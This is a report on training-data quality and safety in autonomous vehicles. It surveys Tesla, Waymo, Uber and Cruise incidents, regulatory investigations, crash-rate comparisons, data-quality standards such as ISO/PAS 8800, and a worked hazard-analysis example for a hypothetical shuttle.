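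Tesla's public statements make it hard to treat fog or glare as outside the system's operational design domain (ODD). In its letter, NHTSA quotes Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and Tesla as claiming that the system can drive in a whiteout. If the ODD has no weather limits, a shortage of fog or glare scenes in the data is by definition a coverage gap.

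Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, but not for the request about training data.

In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) describes a new image-processing network that, according to Tesla, was trained on millions of internet videos and improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. More varied training data could well help in unusual conditions. But Tesla has not said what counts as a critical intervention or what it compared the new version with, so readers cannot tell from this claim whether the low-visibility problem is any smaller.

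### Cameras alone or cameras with other sensors

Musk has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software may rely on the wrong one when their readings conflict. Supporters of cameras add that people drive mainly by sight, that road signs and markings are visual, and that a cheaper set of sensors puts more cars on the road to collect data.

Tesla's answer to glare is a technique it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that the technique eliminates the camera degradation that glare causes. Judging by its name, the technique seems to give the network the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. Raw measurements can preserve detail that ordinary processing discards, but they cannot recover anything the camera never recorded because its pixels were overfilled or the fog was too thick.

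Radar passes through fog easily, and the detector that combined cameras and lidar did best in every condition of the nuScenes-C experiments described earlier. Tesla's staff may have seen the value of radar. The company's first set of answers to NHTSA included a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Without seeing the contents, outsiders cannot tell whether the document describes a general finding or a few incidents.

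快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, mentions earlier reports that Musk overruled Tesla engineers who had warned that rain and sun could blind the cameras. He later conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

That objection was reasonable for the radar of the time, which had trouble separating stopped cars from clutter. It is weaker for a moving vehicle ahead, which radar tracks well. The argument about conflicting sensors is also weaker than it looks, because a car can slow down without determining which sensor is right.

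For the conditions in the nine crashes, the case for a second kind of sensor seems stronger. It is less certain that adding one would reduce crashes overall, because false radar echoes could cause other crashes. Researchers could test this directly by driving the same cars in the same fog and glare with the radar on and off, and comparing how often the cars miss vehicles and how often they brake needlessly.

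### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have cameras, lidar and radar but no human driver. Their best-known failures involve school buses, which drivers in the United States must not pass while the bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out.

In the first incident that NHTSA investigated, a Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and passed its stop arm. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and reported no injuries.

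The cars had often detected the bus. In a September 2025 event described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the car slowed to 5 mph for the bus, then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, points to a bad rule rather than bad data. The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car waiting for a bus could therefore classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on.

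In an incident on 12 January 2026, a person gave a Waymo car wrong operational data. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary findings. The car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", although the lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car drove on. The car sent the query only because it had not determined this itself, and the NTSB is still investigating the probable cause.

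Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus that morning. A planner that learned to handle school buses by copying the traffic around it would learn illegal driving from recordings like this one.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked in 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Either the update did not fully correct the rule or the rule was never the only cause. It is plausible that the training data had too few scenes with partly hidden stop arms, or with buses seen from a side street, but this is undocumented.

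In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging because the period includes parts of two school years. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it, so the lack of citations does not prove that the cars now always stop for school buses.

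In another January incident, in Santa Monica, California, a schoolchild got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between two vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Nothing in the preliminary findings suggests a data defect, because the queue probably hid her until the last moment.

The main question is therefore whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 6.4 metres to stop from 17 mph, but only about 2.8 metres from 10 mph.

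### Flooded roads, roadworks and police officers

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed, drove into the water and was swept away (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on higher-speed roads the cars may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable.

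The perception system gave a useful warning, but the car made the wrong decision in response. The restriction to faster roads suggests a possible reason. Stopping there risks a collision from behind, so the designers may have required more certainty about the water before the car would stop. If so, they gave too much weight to the harm from a needless stop relative to the harm from driving into a flood.

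According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy. These changes keep the cars away from known dangers. The map update does not mean that a map error caused the accident, because developers often find it quicker to restrict where a system drives than to correct how it makes decisions.

The official account of Waymo's errors at roadworks does less to rule out a data defect. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that Waymo cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks. The first case was in Phoenix in early April 2026, when a car did not obey a sign closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving, but its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered active construction lanes in May.

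In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two possible reasons: the car wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" it failed to recognise the construction zone. Wrong priorities would be a planning error. A data defect is also plausible, because failure to recognise the zone could result from an outdated map or too few examples of unusual cones and barriers, but it could also result from a limitation of the model that more examples would not fix. The first version, which NHTSA received on 17 June, and the 2 July version use the same words, so neither shows how many of the entries into construction zones had each cause.

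California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that two more recalls followed on 19 November. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo says these events caused no collisions and that it is still working on a remedy. The only stated cause is "unusual circumstances", which could describe a coverage gap or a planning fault.

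The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. A Waymo followed a police officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The blocked view left a gap in the operational data. But such gaps are normal on a busy street, and a driver is expected to remember an instruction for a few seconds, so the planner or its memory probably failed too. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

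Missing information can also cause a car to stop. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stalled at dead traffic lights. HeadTopics reports that they held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Because the outage affected the whole fleet at once, the cars' individually cautious stops together blocked city streets.

### Three earlier cases

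In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore recognised too late that she was crossing in front of the car.

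Uber had not designed the system to consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and safety culture. The official cause was therefore not a data defect. A gap in data coverage may have contributed to the unstable classification, but the way the software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history would have been dangerous even with a better classifier.

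In March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise recalled the software of 300 vehicles. It said the car had detected both sections of the bus but kept predicting the bus's movement from the front section after the rear section hid it. The car braked too late when the rear section slowed. The sensors could still detect the rear section, so the immediate fault lay in prediction. A data defect is also plausible, because too few recordings of articulated buses could explain why testing missed the fault.

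The Waymo collision of May 2024 is better documented. An empty car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. The pole stood at road level, with no kerb around it. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles and corrected two faults. The software had given the pole a low damage score, underestimating the harm of hitting it, and the map did not show a hard road edge between the pole and the driving path. The missing edge is a documented data defect, although a correct damage score might have prevented the collision even with the edge missing.

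### Ships, aircraft and drones

No official investigation of a ship, aircraft, drone or train accident seems to have found that the training data of a learned navigation component was the cause. These components are newer and less common in such vehicles than in road vehicles, so the lack of such findings does not show that they are safer there.

Investigators have documented accidents in which conventional automation acted on wrong operational data. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket in 1995, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The NTSB found that the cable to the ship's satellite antenna had come loose. The receiver had switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading, and the autopilot kept using these estimates as if they were satellite fixes. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, false readings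 from a single sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. A machine-learning component that relied on the same inputs would be exposed to the same faults.

Two Amazon delivery drones fell during tests in Oregon in December 2024. Bloomberg reported in 2025, based on NTSB records, that false lidar readings in light rain had led the software to treat the drones as already on the ground and cut the power. The fault was in operational data, and the published account does not attribute it to training.

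### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Individual failures do not show whether robotaxis crash more often than human drivers. The most detailed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Waymo's own researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025). They counted the crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver and estimated how many crashes human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities. The human figures come from police reports, adjusted upward for unreported injury crashes.

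They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, but such crashes were so rare that the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%. By December 2025 Waymo claimed 91% fewer serious injuries and 92% fewer injuries to pedestrians, according to NPR. NPR also reported that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

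The human average includes old cars without modern safety equipment. A 2024 study by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed this by comparing liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. However, claims depend on who was at fault, and Waymo took part in this study too. The adjustment for unreported crashes is also an estimate, but a moderate error in it could not explain a difference this large.

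Deaths remain harder to compare. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding 2 million a week. At that pace it would have reached about 240 million by mid-November 2026. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a comparison would need at least 275 million miles, even if there were no deaths. Waymo's software also changed several times during that period.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads they use. The cars could still have a serious defect in one situation that the crash rate doesn't capture. For example, the rate excludes robotaxis that pass a school bus without hitting anyone, as well as human drivers who do the same.

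Tesla's comparison is much weaker. The company reports one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, a ratio of about nine. But *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* reports that Teslas driven by hand with their safety features on travel about 2.0 million miles per major collision, and the ratio between FSD and those cars is only about three.

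Even that ratio compares different kinds of driving. People may use FSD more on easy roads and switch it off in fog, which would shift the harder miles to the manual total. A human also supervises FSD and prevents some of its crashes. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA asks in its letter about the last 15. If a driver takes control eight seconds before a crash, only the longer window includes it.

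Nobody has independently audited Tesla's figures. Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in a June letter to NHTSA and called the analysis behind the figures weak and misleading.

### What incident records leave out

American rules require companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, but the reports can arrive late. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla in October 2025 because it had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Counts of recent crashes based on such reports will therefore be too low.

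The public versions of crash reports can also omit details that would identify a cause. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes two fatal crashes in October 2025 in which other vehicles rear-ended Teslas that had stopped on motorways in Florida and Arizona. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged and the speed was zero, but withheld the crash descriptions, the software versions and whether the roads were within the approved operating area.

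The cars may have braked for an obstacle that was not there, which would suggest faulty perception, or the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep. The public record does not show which happened. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem of redacted records for three further deaths.

The system's involvement in a crash is sometimes uncertain. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not independently confirmed this.

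Companies also differ in how much they can find out about incidents involving their cars. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can examine every car's recordings, whereas Tesla's cars belong to private owners, and Tesla has told NHTSA that its own labelling has been incomplete. Reporting also varies by place. A school district that collects video of cars passing its buses will report more violations than one that does not, even if the cars behave identically. Comparing companies by their number of reported incidents could therefore penalise the company that keeps the best records.

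These records contain almost nothing about training data. A recall filing usually describes what the car did wrong and which software versions were affected, but not how many similar scenes the developers had collected or how annotators had labelled them. NHTSA has taken the unusual step of asking Tesla for its counts of fog, glare and dust examples, but the request covers the monitor, not the network that drives the car. Tesla can also ask the agency to keep its answers confidential.

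Even full access to the training data would not prove what caused a crash. If investigators found only 50 dusty scenes among millions, they would still have to show that more of them would have changed the outcome. The developers could add such scenes, retrain the model and replay the sensor recordings from the crash. They would need to compare several retrained models with several trained on the original data, because training twice on identical data can also produce different results.

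## What standards and regulators require of data

Published standards list the qualities a dataset should have, such as completeness and independence, but seldom specify how much of each is enough. Most are guidance rather than law. Binding transport rules mainly cover how a vehicle behaves, what it records and what its maker reports, and leave the choice of training data to the developer. The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for data quality, but they do not apply directly to cars, aircraft, trains or marine equipment.

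### ISO/PAS 8800 and the life of a dataset

The most detailed guidance for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a Publicly Available Specification, which requires less international agreement than a full standard, and ISO must convert or withdraw it within six years. It covers safety-related systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. Developers use it with ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers unsafe behaviour in systems without faults.

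Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 plan a life cycle for each dataset, starting with its requirements. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025) describes the four steps of this stage. The team studies what the AI system must do and where, analyses how its data could fall short, writes requirements that counter each shortfall, and checks the quality of those requirements. In the hypothetical case of the car that hit a pedestrian at night, the team might find too few images of pedestrians after dark and require 5,000 more.

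In the design stage, the team decides whether to record the images, simulate them or alter existing ones, and how to divide them between training and test data. During implementation, it collects and labels them.

Verification then checks the dataset against its written requirements, while validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Suppose the team collected all 5,000 night-time images under street lamps. The dataset would pass verification because the requirement did not mention lighting, but it should fail validation if the operational design domain (ODD) includes unlit roads.

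Developers must maintain dataset requirements after release. According to Mickle and Nelson, they must be able to update the requirements when the vehicle, the AI system or its operating conditions change, or when someone discovers a new dangerous situation. They must also link each dataset requirement to a safety requirement for the AI system. If a manager later wants to cut the night-time images to save money, the link shows which safety requirement depends on those images.

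*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the guidance as applying to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning, but does not list reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The life cycle therefore seems to fit a pedestrian detector better than a planner that learns in a simulator.

### The nine safety properties

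ISO/PAS 8800 bases the analysis on nine properties of a dataset, and developers can add others. The meanings in the table follow the working definitions of Abbaspour and colleagues, and the examples are hypothetical.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are close to the true values | Boxes around moving trucks are a metre too far forward |
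| Completeness | The data cover the whole ODD, and no required field is empty | A drone's landing-site images include no snow |
| Correctness | The data match the real thing they are meant to show | Simulated radar shows boats without any echoes from waves |
| Independence | Training and test data do not share information that inflates the score | Frames from one runway approach are in both sets |
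| Integrity | Storage and processing do not corrupt the data | A file conversion mirrors some railway images, so signals appear on the wrong side |
| Representativeness | The mix of conditions resembles the mix in use | A ferry sails in rough seas a third of the time, but only 5% of its recordings show them |
| Temporality | The data are recent enough for their use | Railway images predate a change of signal lamps |
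| Traceability | Developers can reconstruct where data came from and how they used them | Nobody can tell which annotators produced a faulty batch of labels |
| Verifiability | Someone can check the dataset objectively | A rule requires night scenes, but the records omit the time of day |

Integrity also fails if someone deliberately alters the data, although ISO leaves cybersecurity to other standards.

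Accuracy and correctness are easy to confuse. Because a simulator sets each boat's position, its labels can be perfectly accurate even if its radar images look nothing like real ones.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A representative test set has few pedestrians at night, perhaps too few to test all the clothing and lighting that a complete set would include. Developers can add night scenes and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the road.

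### What other standards add

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) gives a method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component in any industry. It groups data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. To be relevant, data must suit the vehicle as well as its surroundings. Images from a camera on a truck's roof may be poor training data for a low sports car, even if both use the same roads.

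In guidance from the University of York, balance refers to the proportions of different kinds of examples in a dataset, and completeness refers to how well the dataset covers the conditions in which the system will operate. A dataset with 1,000 images of every type of sign, all taken in sunshine, would be balanced across sign types but incomplete for a detector that must also work in other weather.

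*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies these four criteria to a traffic-sign detector for British roads. The example uses about 52,000 German images in 43 classes. The developers remove signs that do not apply in Britain, which makes the dataset more relevant, but it still lacks British signs that Germany does not use. They also use fewer speed-limit signs and merge rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the data.

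Hawkins warns against balancing the classes in the final test data. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of stop signs and mistakes 1% of other signs for stop signs. In a test with equal numbers of stop signs and other signs, about 99% of its stop-sign detections are right. If only one sign in 50 on the road is a stop sign, the figure falls to about 66%, and every false detection could cause needless braking.

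The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which began to appear in 2024, covers data quality for machine learning in all industries. It provides measures of quality and processes for managing it. Its quality characteristics include representativeness and balance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the 15 characteristics in an older general standard, ISO/IEC 25012, and these two are not among them. A developer can use a measure from the series to find that 4% of labels are missing, but not to determine whether 4% is acceptable for an airport vehicle.

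UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. It includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each item or justify leaving it out. It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show that an assumption in the safety case is false. For example, if developers assumed that 2% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night and the fleet records 10%, they would have to reconsider their data.

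None of these documents is law in itself. A regulator can accept one as evidence, and a carmaker can require its suppliers by contract to follow one.

### Data requirements in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) for AI that assists people or works with them. EASA expects a company seeking approval to write data quality requirements before collecting any data. These requirements cover the data's relevance, origin, accuracy, resolution, completeness and representativeness. They also cover how people label the data, how the company will trace it and protect it from corruption, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets.

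The company then collects data to match its ODD, documents each step of preparation, checks the labels and divides the data into the three sets. It must verify the data throughout. EASA considers a dataset complete if it covers the ODD as fully as the company's own requirements specify, so the company proposes the threshold and EASA judges whether to accept it.

EASA commissioned a research project called MLEAP to study how companies could demonstrate these qualities. Its 2024 final report compared methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and found no single method that suits every kind of data.

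Coverage is easier to check when the data have only a few measured variables. Suppose the operational design domain (ODD) of a landing aid has five variables, including distance, height and visibility. Dividing each into ten ranges gives 100,000 combinations, and developers can count how many of these their data include. But the count overstates coverage if images in the same combination differ in something nobody recorded, such as reflections from a wet surface.

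In November 2025 EASA proposed turning its guidance into formal specifications and accepted comments until February 2026. It planned a further proposal to apply the specifications to particular fields of aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, have been preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that companies could use to show compliance. The standard was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety contains principles and plans but no binding data requirements.

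### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Providers must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. They must document where the data came from and how they prepared it, look for harmful biases, and identify gaps and ways to address them.

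However, the Act exempts products covered by certain transport laws from nearly all its provisions, including Article 10. These laws cover cars and trucks, motorcycles, farm vehicles, civil aviation, railways and marine equipment. When the European Commission writes certain new rules under them, it must consider the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Carmakers therefore don't have to comply with Article 10 directly, but its requirements could later apply to self-driving cars through vehicle-approval rules.

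Article 10 does apply to some related systems, such as AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, which could include software that controls signals across a city. The Act as adopted in 2024 also covered safety components in recreational boats that need outside assessment, so an automatic docking system on a yacht could face a data duty that one on a cargo ship does not.

The EU has postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The delay makes little difference to makers of self-driving cars, because Article 10 does not bind them directly.

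### Transport rules on road and at sea

United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, sets numerical requirements for driving. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. The car must also record when the system was active and when it prompted the driver to take over. The regulation does not specify how many pedestrians the training data must contain.

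In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving in general. Under the draft, a manufacturer would need a safety management system and a safety case, and would have to monitor and report on its vehicles in service. An approval authority could use the safety case to question the training data, but would have no fixed amount of data to judge the answer against.

The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships is also goal-based. It describes what functions such as navigation must achieve and leaves the technical means largely to designers. Under a timetable agreed in 2025, member states were due to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026, and a mandatory code would take effect in January 2032.

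In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which sets requirements for training data. NHTSA can demand information once it suspects a defect, as it did when it asked Tesla for counts of fog and glare examples. In January 2025 it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would include independent assessments. American regulators thus tend to examine training data after crashes, whereas a European authority can ask about it before approving a vehicle.

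Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act provides for companies to share safety information with the authorities, but does not specify what training data must contain.

China has required data recorders in new automated vehicles since January 2026, but its mapping and data-security rules affect training data more directly. Only licensed organisations may carry out detailed surveying, and companies need official clearance to send important vehicle data abroad. A foreign developer might therefore be unable to combine its Chinese recordings freely with those from other countries. These rules protect security and privacy, but could leave models trained outside China with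 too little data on Chinese driving conditions.

### Whether standards should set thresholds

Critics argue that a requirement for "sufficient" data is too vague to enforce. Abbaspour and colleagues describe existing standards as high-level guidance. In *Sufficiency of training data*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks for data that are "sufficiently representative" and provide "sufficient coverage", but gives no number for either.

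In an example from Mickle and Nelson, the requirement for the model is specific but the requirement for its data is vague. The model's probability of missing a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive frames must be below one in a million per hour. The data must demonstrate "sufficient diversity" of pedestrians, so one developer might consider 100 wheelchair users sufficient while another includes 10,000.

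ISO says in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, so each project must make its own safety argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar principle in ISO 8000, a general series of standards on data quality, under which the same data can meet one requirement and fail another.

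A universal error threshold would be hard to set because some vehicles encounter a given object far more often than others. Suppose a company allows one missed stop sign per 1,000 miles. A city taxi that encounters 500 stop signs over that distance can miss 0.2% of them, while a long-distance truck that encounters 20 can miss 5%. A single percentage limit would be either too lax for the taxi or needlessly strict for the truck.

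Hawkins shows how a developer can derive thresholds for a particular use. The example starts with the permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and the distance at which the car must detect a sign to be able to stop. From these, the developers derive a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, which they convert into a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

But the threshold can be read in different ways. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector could meet it while missing one sign in 20 in every frame. The city taxi would then miss 25 signs per 1,000 miles instead of one.

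The example has no comparable threshold for the amount of data. It requires images of every viable combination of six features, but sets no minimum number for each combination. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each. That makes 1,728 combinations, though some may never occur. One image of each of the 43 classes in every combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset contains.

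*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. Werling and colleagues see a weakness in how the standards handle error limits for individual components. They argue that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already divided the risk allowed for the whole vehicle into these limits, while ISO 21448 suggests doing so but is vague about how.

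They illustrate their own method with a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the sensors' miss rates as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Supporting that estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data as testing the sensors separately.

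The result depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If fog blinded two sensors together in one encounter in 1,000, the car would fail to brake about 90 times as often as the calculation predicts. A sample of 1,000 encounters could easily contain no such case. A threshold for the amount of data is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions about which sensors can fail together.

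Some regulators set a numerical target for the whole vehicle. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Developers can start from this figure, but they still have to work out what it implies for their pedestrian detector and its training data.

A precise numerical requirement can also be a poor one. Abbaspour and colleagues propose that annotated pedestrians in a dataset be no more than 70% hidden. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass, so requiring a minimum number of partly hidden pedestrians would do more for safety. An example that is 70.1% hidden would fail, but annotators are unlikely to agree on how much of a pedestrian is hidden to within a tenth of a percentage point.

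ISO's reply is convincing for completeness and representativeness, which depend on where and how a vehicle operates. It is less convincing for independence, integrity and traceability, because a standard could apply some of the same rules to nearly any vehicle. It could forbid splitting neighbouring video frames between training and test data, or require a record of where every image came from.

A standard could require developers to state their own threshold even for completeness, and to show how they calculated it from the permitted risk. ISO/PAS 8800 already requires developers to link each dataset requirement to a safety requirement and to justify the safety requirements in writing. But linking "5,000 night-time images" to "detect pedestrians at night" does not show that 5,000 images are enough.

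## How to assess data-quality risk, with a worked example

Standards leave most thresholds to the developer, so each team has to work out how much data it needs and which errors it can accept. The following example shows one way to do this for a hypothetical shuttle bus, using illustrative figures throughout. The bus runs on city streets by day and night, in dry weather and rain, at up to 50 km/h, and detects pedestrians with cameras and lidar.

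### Step 1: trace a hazard to a data requirement

The hazard is that the shuttle brakes too late for a pedestrian crossing ahead. Suppose it reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s² on a wet road, because harder braking could throw standing passengers to the floor. From 50 km/h it travels 7 metres before braking and 32 metres while braking, so it must detect the pedestrian at least 39 metres away. If it first detects them at 30 metres, it hits them at about 27 km/h, and if it first detects them at 15 metres, it hits them at about 43 km/h.

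One missed frame does not delay braking, so the requirement should cover a sequence of frames. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) requires that, within any sequence of N images, a pedestrian detector must detect each pedestrian in the critical range well enough to avoid a collision. The shuttle's team adopts a similar rule and counts a miss when the detector loses a pedestrian for long enough to delay braking.

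The team then asks how its data could cause a miss. Four methods from conventional safety engineering can help.

Analysts use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to look for departures from what the designers intended. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that analysts divide the system into parts called nodes, list the attributes of each node, and combine the attributes with guide words such as "no", "less" and "other than". For the shuttle, one node is the set of training images and one attribute is night-time pedestrians.

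- "Less" suggests that the dataset has too few pedestrians at night, perhaps because the recording crew went home at six. The team therefore sets a minimum number.
- "Other than" suggests that the night scenes are of the wrong kind. They might all show dry roads, whereas wet asphalt reflects headlights. The team therefore requires a minimum number on wet roads too.

*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) mentions a version of HAZOP for computer vision. In its example, applying the guide word "more" to light intensity suggests overexposed objects. For the shuttle, that might mean a pedestrian in another bus's headlights.

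The method first became popular in the process industries. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) warns that its success depends heavily on the analysts' ability. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten attributes and seven guide words give 70 deviations for a single dataset, and those deviations form 2,415 possible pairs.

Fault tree analysis starts with the accident and works back to its causes. Suppose the shuttle hits a pedestrian only if the detector misses them and a separate lidar-based emergency brake also fails. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the brake fails in 2% of encounters, both fail in 0.02%, provided the failures are independent. The tree then branches into possible causes of the miss, such as wrong labels or a dirty lens. Heavy rain can cause both failures, so they may not be independent, and the true figure could be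 much higher.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part could fail and work out what would follow. *The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies this method to the process of building a model, which it divides into 11 steps from requesting data to analysing feedback. Several of the team work at Torc, which develops self-driving trucks. Analysts rate each failure's severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

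This number can be misleading. A failure with ratings of 10, 2 and 3 scores 60, the same as one with ratings of 3, 4 and 5, although the first might kill someone. The shuttle's team should therefore review every failure with a high severity rating, whatever its score. In 2019, American and German car industry bodies replaced the number in their joint handbook with tables that give priority to severity.

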